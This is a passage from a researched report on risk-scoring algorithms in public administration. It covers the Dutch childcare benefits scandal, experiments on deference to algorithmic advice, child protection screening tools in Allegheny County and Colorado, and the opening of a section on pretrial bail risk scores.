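The indicator's influence is harder to establish. The director said that being non-Dutch raised the score but could not make it high on its own, and the state secretary said it made selection slightly more likely. Both spoke for the organisation under investigation, and neither gave a figure. A scorecard extract from May 2018 shows a nine-point gap between the indicator's two possible answers, but this means little without the points for the other indicators. The indicator's weight fell over the years until it no longer helped to predict errors. The office dropped it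 in October 2018 for that reason, not because anyone had judged it unfair.

The model did not use second nationalities, so it treated someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality as Dutch. Officials did look up second nationalities in a different kind of investigation, described below.

### What the reviewing official could see

An official who opened a selected file knew that the system had picked it but not why, because the score came without the indicators behind it. The official could read what the parent had entered, look up the parent's nationality, telephone or ask for documents, and then approve or change the award.

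The officials knew that a file was under suspicion but not why, so they had to search the whole application for something wrong. If they had known that the model had reacted to a nursery 80 kilometres from the family's home, they could have asked about the distance and closed the file once the parent explained it. They also could not tell when nationality had made the difference to a score, so they could not discount it. Hiding the reasons does have an advantage, since an official who does not know them has to assess the claim independently, but these officials still knew that the file was suspect.

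Parents knew even less. Amnesty International reports that when they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the tax authority often did not answer. The model's opacity only partly explains this, because officials could have told parents what the review had found, even though they could not have explained why the system had selected the file.

Selection also delayed payment. Amnesty International describes this as a suspension of benefits. The state secretary said that payment always came somewhat later, but that the office did not stop anyone's benefit before investigating, unlike in some group fraud cases. The passage Amnesty cites from the data protection findings describes a delay in paying a new or changed award, with any arrears paid afterwards, so the state secretary's account seems more accurate. The difference may have been slight for a parent on a low income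 with a monthly nursery bill.

### How a small error became a large debt

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they paid their share late or incompletely, or if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, the tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit.

The strict rule was harshest on the families least able to pay, because the benefit covered a larger share of their childcare costs. For example, a low-income family with costs of €15,000 a year might receive a benefit of 96 percent, the maximum rate according to Amnesty International. The state would pay €14,400 and the family should pay €600. If the family paid only €500, a proportionate correction would be to recognise €14,900 in costs, allow 96 percent of that and reclaim €96. Under the strict rule, the family would owe all €14,400. A high-income family with the same costs and a rate of 33.3 percent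 would owe about €5,000 for the same €100 shortfall.

The reviewing official could also label the parent a fraudster, however minor the error. If a parent with that label had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000 in total, the tax authority recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. The low-income family in the example would have passed both thresholds because of a missing €100. The authority used the €3,000 threshold solely to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. This fixed rule needed no machine learning, and it may well have done more damage than the nationality indicator. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage.

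The statute did not clearly require any of this, and the parliamentary committee criticised the administrative courts for upholding a harsh reading of it for many years. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, abandoned that reading only in October 2019, when it accepted that the tax authority could reclaim an amount in proportion to the error. Until then, Dutch parents who appealed faced judges who agreed with the tax authority about the rule, whereas Australian tribunal members had set aside individual Robodebts.

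The authority also had a financial reason to be strict. It had to show that its new fraud detection methods covered their costs through the money reclaimed from alleged fraudsters. Like Robodebt's savings target, this requirement rewarded the organisation for raising debts whether or not they were correct.

### Group investigations without the model

Some of the harshest treatment began with a tip-off rather than a risk score. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to pursue people who organised fraud for others, which often investigated childcare agencies and the parents who used them. Tips came from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax authority. The tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it did not use the model to choose these cases, although staff sometimes looked up the scores of parents already under suspicion. In some of these cases the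 tax authority stopped benefits before investigating. An official advisory committee found institutional bias in how it had treated the parents.

Staff also searched their databases by nationality. After a tip about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they retrieved the records of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The state secretary said this search led to no further action and should never have happened. Amnesty International reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Staff used database queries and spreadsheets in these investigations, so switching off the risk model would not have prevented this discrimination. One weekly query that included nationality was still running in June 2020, and its results went to a mailbox that staff ignored.

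Outsiders struggled to find this out. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office conceded in April 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. According to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, there was no sign that anyone had deliberately misled the data protection authority. The government's internal data protection officer had also questioned the benefits office after a complaint, accepted its answers, and told the complainant that nothing was wrong.

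### How much of the harm came from the model

The strict repayment rules look like the main cause of financial ruin, while the model influenced which families were exposed to them. If the office had kept the rules but selected files at random, non-Dutch parents would not have faced extra scrutiny from the model. Parents caught with a small error, however, could still have owed the full benefit. If the office had kept the model but reclaimed only what it had overpaid, the discrimination would have remained, but for most families it would have meant a request for documents, a late payment and perhaps a modest bill.

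The number of files supports this reading. At 100 a month, the model would have sent officials about 7,000 applications between the start of 2013 and October 2018, and not all of those can have ended in a debt. The government has since compensated roughly six times that many parents, so the model probably did not select most of the victims. The comparison is crude, because officials may have reviewed more than 100 files a month under the 0.8 rule.

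The official findings also do not establish that reviewers showed automation bias. The model flagged files for checking, and the reviewers checked them. The tax authority itself more clearly over-relied on the model, because it used the scores for years without first assessing whether they might discriminate and gave its staff no way to question them.

### Compensation in 2026

The government promised every parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000. More than 69,000 parents applied, and by the end of 2025 the agency handling compensation had assessed almost all of them. According to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, payments totalled just over €1.7 billion and averaged about €40,400 per recognised parent, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents. About 60 percent of them received the €30,000 minimum.

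A flat minimum payment means parents don't have to prove every loss, but some will receive more than they lost. When asked how often compensation exceeded the actual damage, the government gave this breakdown but no estimate.

The recovery operation is not finished, and nearly 14,000 parents have objected to a decision that rejected their claim. Others have waited a long time for a full settlement because they suffered additional damage, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026). Computable reported that the data protection authority separately fined the finance minister €2.75 million. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

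### Three experiments on following advice

The scandal cannot show whether officials trust an algorithm more than they would trust a human expert, because no comparable group received the same advice from a person. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that included this comparison.

Participants played members of a secondary school's board who had to choose which one of three teachers to let go after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. They told both groups that the scores had proved 95 percent accurate.

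The scores always conflicted with the written assessments. One teacher scored 4 and the others 6 and 8, but the lowest-scoring teacher's written assessment was either mixed or the best of the three, never the worst. Participants who let her go were therefore following the score against the written evidence.

The first two experiments, in February and March 2020, recruited members of the public through a commercial panel. This was somewhat realistic because Dutch school boards include lay volunteers. The researchers ran the third experiment in February 2021 with civil servants from ministries, local and provincial government, water boards, defence and the police. They invited 3,294 people, and 1,345 completed the survey.

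The second and third experiments also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name and others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. For this comparison the researchers included only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third. The table shows the share of participants who let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

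| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Teacher with Dutch surname | Teacher with Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% | Not compared | Not compared |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Participants did not defer to the algorithm. Among members of the public, the source of the score made no statistically significant difference in either experiment (p = 0.88 and p = 0.50) or in the pooled data. About 80 percent ignored the score and dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. The pooled sample was large enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points, so a smaller tendency to favour the algorithm could have gone undetected. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants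 (p = 0.006).

The researchers call the surname result in the second experiment selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. The result depends on a small number of people. About 47 of 383 participants let the low-scoring teacher go when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 35 of 409 when she had a Dutch one. The difference is significant on the one-sided test that the researchers registered in advance (p = 0.042), but not on the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). It was also no longer significant when they excluded participants who had not read the task properly.

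Most of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share who followed it rose from 6.2 percent for a Dutch surname to 12.9 percent for a Moroccan one. In the algorithm group, the share rose only from 10.6 to 11.6 percent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that the difference between these increases could be due to chance (p = 0.147), and they conclude that selective following occurs with both kinds of advice. That is a fair reading of the statistics, but the experiment contains little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

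The pattern reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to let the low-scoring teacher go if she had a Moroccan surname (p = 0.020), whether the score came from the algorithm or the consultants. The survey went out weeks after the cabinet resigned, and a third of the participants mentioned the benefits scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the reluctance to follow the algorithm was smaller and no longer significant (6.9 percent against 8.8 percent for the consultants).

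Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that participants may instead have given the answers they thought looked best, especially since the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. There is also no earlier result for civil servants, so nobody knows whether they would have shown the stereotype pattern before the scandal.

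The paper presents the scandal as an example of selective following, in which officials accepted scores that matched their prejudices. Some officials clearly were prejudiced. But the scandal fits this description less well than the paper suggests, because reviewers could not see what a score was based on, and the model did not use dual nationality, which the paper lists among the reasons for selection.

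### What the experiments say about obedience to machines

The results are good evidence against the claim that officials blindly obey machines, at least when they can see contrary evidence, but they do not show that the participants decided well. The researchers had described the scores as 95 percent accurate. If that was true, many of the participants who overrode the scores may have let the wrong teacher go. The task had no correct answer, so the results cannot show whether participants were right to doubt the scores or relied on them too little.

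The experiments also made it unusually easy to disagree with the score. Participants saw the score and the written assessment side by side in a table, while a Dutch benefits official had to look for evidence that a parent's claim was sound. Participants made one decision, with no backlog and no manager who wanted debts recovered, and nobody lost a job or a benefit because of their answers.

Experience with a system may matter most. Automation bias has appeared repeatedly in studies of aviation and healthcare, where people work with reliable systems every day. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their participants were more sceptical because they had little experience of algorithms, or had just watched one fail in public, and that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that usually work. Because a survey with a single decision cannot test this, records of real decisions are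 a better guide to what professionals do at work. The next section covers such decisions by child protection workers, who overrode wrong scores in live cases.

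## Child protection screening: a hybrid model that improved decisions

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, the local child protection agency has to decide whether to send an investigator. Agencies in the United States handle about four million such calls a year, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), and they do not have the staff to visit every family. A mistake in either direction can be serious. If the agency does not investigate, the child may come to more harm, but an investigation is intrusive and occasionally ends with a court moving the children into foster care.

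Some agencies now show their screeners, the staff who make this decision, a computer-generated risk score that they are free to disagree with. The evidence on this arrangement includes a randomised trial, rare in this field, that tracked children's later hospital visits. The results are encouraging, but several are statistically fragile.

### What the score predicts and what it leaves out

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool gives each child in a report a score from 1 to 20. The tool's model estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

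The estimated probability of removal rises steeply with the score. In a similar tool in Colorado, it is below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. Even a child with the top score is therefore slightly more likely to stay at home than to enter foster care. The developers used removal as a stand-in for serious maltreatment because it is one of the more reliable facts in an agency's own records. It is an imperfect measure because a court may leave a maltreated child at home, and removal depends partly on what the agency does.

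The score is based mainly on a family's history, such as earlier reports and, in Allegheny, contact with the courts, the jail and other county services. It does not use the new allegation. Screeners know what the caller has just said and how reliable that kind of caller tends to be. They may also know that the parents recently separated, or that an investigator looked into the same complaint last month and closed it.

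Pennsylvania law limits the score's influence by requiring counties to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Screeners have discretion only over the other reports, which mostly concern neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. These made up 79 percent of the county's reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

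### How screeners handled wrong scores

The first version of the Allegheny tool combined two models. One predicted removal within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted a new report within two years if it did not. Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If one child scored 15 for removal and 1 for a new report, and a sibling scored 3 and 10, the screen showed 15.

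If any child's removal score (the "placement score") was 18 or more, the report also carried a "mandatory screen-in" label. The county could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

For about the first year and a half, some of the scores were wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zero instead of the real figure, so part of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some errors were large enough to wrongly add or omit the mandatory label.

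In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how screeners respond to bad advice. They recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the score shown to screeners. They excluded reports the county was legally required to investigate and those about families with an open investigation. That left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

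The county investigated 66 percent of reports with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those labelled by mistake, so staff overrode the wrong label in 43 percent of cases. They did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. The investigators' visits supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated families with an understated score went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

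This is good evidence that the screeners did not follow the score blindly, but it does not prove that they recognised errors. A screener who ignored the score and read the file would also have agreed more often with the correct score, because the file contained the facts the faulty queries had missed. Screeners did take some notice of the tool. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent afterwards.

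The 57 percent figure also means that most families with a mistaken label were investigated. Some may have been visited only because of a software fault, though the screeners may have had other reasons. The "correct" score is only what the model would have produced with the right data, and it may not lead to the right decision.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the figures behind each score. Instead, screeners apparently compensated for it one file at a time, without anyone realising that the system was broken. That protected many families, but it also shows why an agency should count overrides and look for patterns in them, since a supervisor who approves a single override learns very little about the software.

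### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

About half of the reports Allegheny County receives involve a Black child, although Black people make up 13.5 percent of its population. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) used corrected scores to estimate what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every report with a score of 15 or more, and compared the results with workers' actual decisions between August 2016 and May 2018.

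| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The gap in decisions by workers using the tool was therefore less than half what the score alone would have produced. The result held at every cut-off from 10 to 20, though the cut-off of 15 gives one of the largest differences. But the county never automated the decision and says it never would, so it is more useful to compare these workers with workers before the tool. On that comparison the gap narrowed by only 2.3 points, and Cheng and colleagues caution that other policy changes could explain it. In their figures, investigations rose for both Black and white children, and the gap narrowed because they rose more for white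 children.

To learn how workers made decisions, the researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. Many of them thought the score was too high for families with long records in public systems, and Black families in the county have more such records. One report scored 20, but the screener wanted to close it because the child was already in custody and an investigation would serve no purpose. Another was labelled low-risk, but the screener wanted to investigate because the mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine and there had been a similar report before. This fieldwork took place several years after the decisions in the table, so it offers a plausible explanation of the numbers but cannot confirm it.

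The smaller gap came with an apparent loss of accuracy. Judged by how well they predicted removals and new reports, the score alone would have been right in 51.0 percent of cases and the workers were right in 46.5 percent. The workers objected to that test because a new report may come from a feuding ex-partner, and a removal within two years has little to do with whether there is food in the fridge today. Nobody has measured whether the score or the workers are better at the task the workers believe they are doing.

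Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied what happened when the county added a score to human judgement. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the scoring tool. The data cover 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that the county could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards. Among reports with similar scores and allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and narrowed by 3.1 points.

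The overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived and then widened again. The improvement lasted only among reports with scores of 18 or more, where the gap shrank by 6 points, or 65 percent. The gap in removals within three months of a report also roughly halved, but this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level when Rittenhouse and colleagues use abuse reports, which the tool could not affect, as a control group. Investigators never see the score, so removals probably changed because investigators visited different families.

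Some reports that the county declined to investigate were followed by a child's removal from home within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports about white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of reports about Black children. It therefore seems unlikely that the county narrowed the gap by overlooking Black children in danger.

Rittenhouse and colleagues think the supervisor rule produced much of the benefit, because the lasting effect appears among the high-scoring reports it covers. But Cheng and colleagues advise caution with such rules because they may discourage useful disagreement. The rule may have prompted screeners to investigate white families they would previously have passed over, since missed cases fell proportionally more among white children. It could have done this while still leaving room for disagreement, because overrides remained common. Using corrected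 scores, Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21 percent of the children with a mandatory label.

### The randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills studied a trial in a large Colorado county that randomly assigned whether staff could see a family's score. This design avoids mistaking other changes over time for the tool's effect, as a before-and-after comparison can. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Households that were reported again stayed in their original group, so staff could never see scores for the comparison group, except for about 80 children whose family structure changed.

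In this county, a team of about five workers discusses each report. They look up the family's history, one of them reads the allegation aloud, and another takes notes. During the trial, someone, usually the supervisor, then opened the tool. It showed scores for half of the families and none for the others. The team kept talking until everyone agreed on a decision.

Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it. The notes record a score in 73 percent of the discussions where one was available. Teams probably looked more often than that, because they may not always have written the number down. They did not have to follow the score, and their training used examples to warn against relying on it alone.

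The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records. These records are useful because the agency's data reflect its own decisions, while a hospital will record a child's broken arm whether or not the agency opened a case. The researchers had chosen their outcomes in advance and listed them in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publish plans for trials before seeing the results.

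| Hospital outcome | Change when the score was available | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Visits for injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority visits | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| Combined index of six kinds of visit | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1 percent of the index | −60% | 0.004 |

The teams investigated about 30 percent of children in both groups, so the improvement did not come from investigating more children. Injury visits fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29 percent fall.

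These results are promising, but less solid than the headline figure suggests. The fall in injuries is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The combined index narrowly is, but Grimon and Mills had preregistered its six components, not the index itself. They also hadn't preregistered the most striking result, about the worst 1 percent. However, all six components moved in the right direction, and there was no improvement among children whose score was temporarily unavailable when a team tried to look it up, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement. The trial found no significant change in removals or new reports, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

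### How a score can help people who do not follow it

The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores, even though children with higher scores later had more hospital visits.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams effort. Without it, the teams had to piece together a family's history from scattered records. With a summary, they could spend more of the discussion on whether the new allegation represented a change. The score estimates how much danger a child is in, but the team has to judge how much an investigation would help. A family with a score of 18 might have been investigated three months earlier, and another visit might achieve little. A family with a score of 6 might have a new problem that a visit could address.

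Several findings fit this account. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores later had fewer hospital visits of the relevant kinds (significant at the 10 percent level). The teams had apparently become better at recognising families who did not need a visit. Investigators found existing injuries in about 11 percent of the cases they investigated, up from 6 percent. They did not normally know the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder.

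Teams with a score also mentioned siblings or custody more often in their notes (up 4.1 percentage points, p = 0.059) and used more words about time, such as "new" or "previous" (up 4.3 points, p = 0.039). The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

Word counts are a rough guide to what people were thinking. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any number at all might have reminded teams to consider the family's history. If so, a simple checklist could have had some of the same effect for less than the tool's cost of about $280,000 over two years.

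### Would the score have done as well alone?

Software did not make the decisions for any group in the trial, because state law requires investigations in some low-scoring cases and rules them out in some high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if it had. They took the children whose teams had not seen scores, ranked them by score, and assumed that the agency had investigated the top 30 percent. Each child then fell into one of four categories.

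| | Score would have led to an investigation | Score would not have led to one |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume that the child would have done just as well without a visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right favours the software, since some of those children probably benefited from a visit. In the bottom left, a child with actual harm *y* gets an estimated harm of max(*y* − *R*, *H*), where *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation and *H* is the lowest possible harm value, meaning no relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows *R*, so the researchers tried a range of values.

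For realistic values of *R*, children did better in the group where teams could see the score than they would have done under this generous version of automation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result in saying that people with the score "would outperform" automation. The estimate provides no evidence that automation would have done better, but it does not rule that out, especially with a more accurate model.

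A second calculation tested a rule closer to Allegheny's supervisor rule. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not have the tool, and only 0.1 above when they did (p = 0.070 for the improvement). A rule forcing an investigation might therefore have helped the children whom teams without the tool did not investigate, but teams that could see the score had already found most of the children such a rule would have caught.

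### Which equity results hold up

In the group without scores, hospital harm was higher among Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families than among other children. The estimate for Black children was also higher, but imprecise. Access to the score reduced these gaps by an estimated 50 to 80 percent, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the authors have since traced to an error in their use of a statistical command.

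The evidence is somewhat stronger on who gets investigated. Without the tool, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similar score. With it, the rates were comparable. This change is statistically significant, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The investigation rate for all Black children fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

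Human judgement appears to have protected other families from being investigated because of the score. If the agency had followed the score alone, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without it. American judges have often done the opposite when overriding risk scores, as the next section describes.

### Trials and audits with different results

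Another Colorado county, Douglas, ran its own trial of a similar tool. The tool's developers had checked its scores against severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019). Access to the scores slightly shortened discussions and somewhat changed which families the county investigated. The trial could not show whether children were better off, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. The trial also assigned scores to teams by the day, so a family could move between groups with each new report.

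The county let researchers film some of the meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, only some of which came with a score. It found just two in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some unexplained cuts.

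Otherwise, teams welcomed scores that matched their own judgement and gave little weight to those in the middle of the scale. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted them, they usually explained why the tool must be wrong. Some of these explanations were sound, such as that the tool didn't take the current allegation into account. But people who can always explain away a disagreement will also dismiss scores that should have made them reconsider. This looks more like under-reliance than automation bias.

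The Douglas transcripts conflict less with the larger trial than they seem to. Decisions in Douglas had no significant relationship with the scores (p = 0.72), but the same was roughly true in the county where outcomes improved. When teams saw the score may matter more. Douglas teams were supposed to open it after reaching a first conclusion, when it could only confirm or challenge what they already thought. In the larger trial, teams saw it before they discussed what to do, so it could influence which questions they asked. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the filming also took place soon after Douglas introduced the tool, when few staff understood it.

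A newer trial in Northampton County tested scores at a later stage, when supervisors decide which investigations need closer attention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals, reports more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. It found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Here, decisions did move in the direction of the score. A score can evidently help in more than one way. However, fewer reports to an agency are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries, especially if some of the children are no longer at home.

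All of these results depend on a reasonably good score. Danish researchers used a freedom of information request to get partial access to Decision Support, an algorithm meant to help caseworkers identify children at risk. Their audit, *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), was the algorithm's first formal evaluation. It found that the algorithm used poor proxies for maltreatment, gave inconsistent scores and discriminated by age. The algorithm also suffered from information leakage, which means that its developers let it use information it would not have in practice, making it look more accurate than it was.

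Many caseworkers in Allegheny caught bad scores, but the fault there affected a minority of scores by a large amount, in a tool that was otherwise informative. Human oversight may not be enough when the advice is unreliable every day. Workers can learn to ignore it, which makes the tool a waste of money, or they can follow it and make worse decisions. The auditors advise against using this kind of algorithm in child protection. Their findings support that advice for Decision Support, but an audit of one flawed tool cannot show that a better one would fail.

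### Biased records and the surveillance of poor families

Critics say a score trained on past decisions can reproduce past prejudice, an objection also made to the Dutch tax authority's risk model. The Oregon Department of Human Services responded by statistically adjusting its screening tool to counter bias in the historical data, but it dropped the tool in 2022 amid concern about bias.

Another way to respond to the critics is to check the score against an outcome the agency does not control. In the Colorado trial, children with higher scores had more harm recorded by hospitals, and this held within each of the main racial, income and gender groups. The scores therefore reflected real danger to children and not only the agency's habits. This does not fully answer the critics, because a score can track risk within every group and still be too high for one of them.

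The objection about poverty is that using a public clinic adds to a parent's file, while seeing a private therapist does not. Allegheny County replied that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. It also removed benefits data from the model in 2018. But as a supervisor told Cheng and colleagues, poorer families also have more of the other public records that can raise a score, such as those for mental health care.

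Evidence from Colorado suggests that this objection is strong against automation but weaker when people can ignore the score. The teams there did not investigate low-income children at a higher rate than other children, although following the score alone would have led them to.

Families and their lawyers have a separate complaint that the algorithm is opaque. The Associated Press reported that this worries Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents at risk of losing their children. The county withholds the score from the investigators and caseworkers who later deal with the family, so it should not directly influence their view of the parents. However, this protection does not help a family challenge the initial decision to investigate them.

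### Design features that may explain the success

None of these studies varied the design of the tool to see what mattered, so the explanations rest on comparison and informed guesswork.

The most persuasive explanation is that the workers knew they had important information that the score lacked. The Colorado agency kept the current allegation out of the tool, partly to remind staff that their own work still counted. It also gave them a prediction and left the recommendation to them. Screeners always have the caller's allegation to start from. The Dutch benefits officials in the previous section also received scores without reasons, but they had no separate account of what might be wrong with a suspect file.

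Access to the original records probably helped too, because Allegheny's screeners could look up the history that the faulty queries had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing screeners only a score may even have been safer than showing them a summary of the figures behind it, because they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking. But they also suggest that displaying the figures could have exposed the fault. An agency could get both benefits by giving the figures to the people who maintain the system and having screeners consult the records directly.

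Discussion is another likely factor. Colorado's teams had to agree on each decision, and Allegheny's screeners worked with a supervisor and often consulted colleagues across the room. In that setting, a worker who wants to follow or dismiss a score has to give a reason that others accept. Some racial and social gaps shrank more in the Colorado trial when larger teams used the tool, but team size was not randomized, and larger teams did not measurably reduce harm. The Douglas County workers also decided in groups, and their discussions mostly produced reasons to dismiss the score.

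Many of Allegheny's screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, like the operators Bainbridge described. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would be as good at noticing that a score does not fit the file. Grimon and Mills followed their workers for only 17 months and call for longer studies of how such tools affect staff skills. Until such studies exist, an agency could have new screeners assess some reports without the score, as Colorado's teams did for half of the families in the trial.

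## Pretrial risk scores: when human overrides make decisions worse

Colorado's child protection teams appear to have made better decisions when they could see a risk score and were free to ignore it. American judges who decide which defendants wait for trial in jail are often free to override a score too, but the most detailed study of their overrides estimates that nine in ten would do better to follow it. This is the strongest evidence so far that human judgement can make decisions worse than an automated recommendation would. Results differ in other courts, partly because a score can rank defendants well by risk but be paired with a poorly chosen cutoff for detention.

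### The bail decision and its missing outcomes

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision or drug treatment, demand money bail, or order detention. A defendant who cannot pay bail also stays in jail. The defendant has not yet been convicted, so the decision is supposed to rest on a prediction of whether they would miss a court date or commit a new offence if released.

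A risk score makes that prediction from records. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 American counties use, draws on the defendant's age and criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. A separate formula turns these into a recommendation. Albright (2025) stresses in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that this second step is a value judgement. If a defendant is predicted to have a 20 percent chance of rearrest, someone must still decide whether that is too high.

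It is hard to check whether a score predicts better than a judge. Researchers can observe whether a released defendant gets into trouble, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Suppose a judge jailed 50 people who would have been released based on their scores. Researchers could estimate how they would have behaved from released defendants of the same age and record. But if the judge jailed them for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat against a witness, the estimate would make the score look safer than it is.

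### The New York estimate

Much of the support for the claim that algorithms could beat judges at this task comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases. To avoid needing outcomes for defendants who had been jailed, they relied on the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They could start with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and let the model pick which of them to jail until it was as strict as a stricter judge.

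In a broader policy simulation, using the model's predictions to decide whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with as many people jailed as under the judges, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. This could be done while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" in these figures mostly means missing a court date, which is the risk New York judges base the decision on (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*).

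A later paper by Rambachan supports a more modest claim, estimating that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. But the New York simulation replaced the judge with a model, whereas most courts give the judge a score and let the judge overrule it.

### Comparing 62 judges with the score

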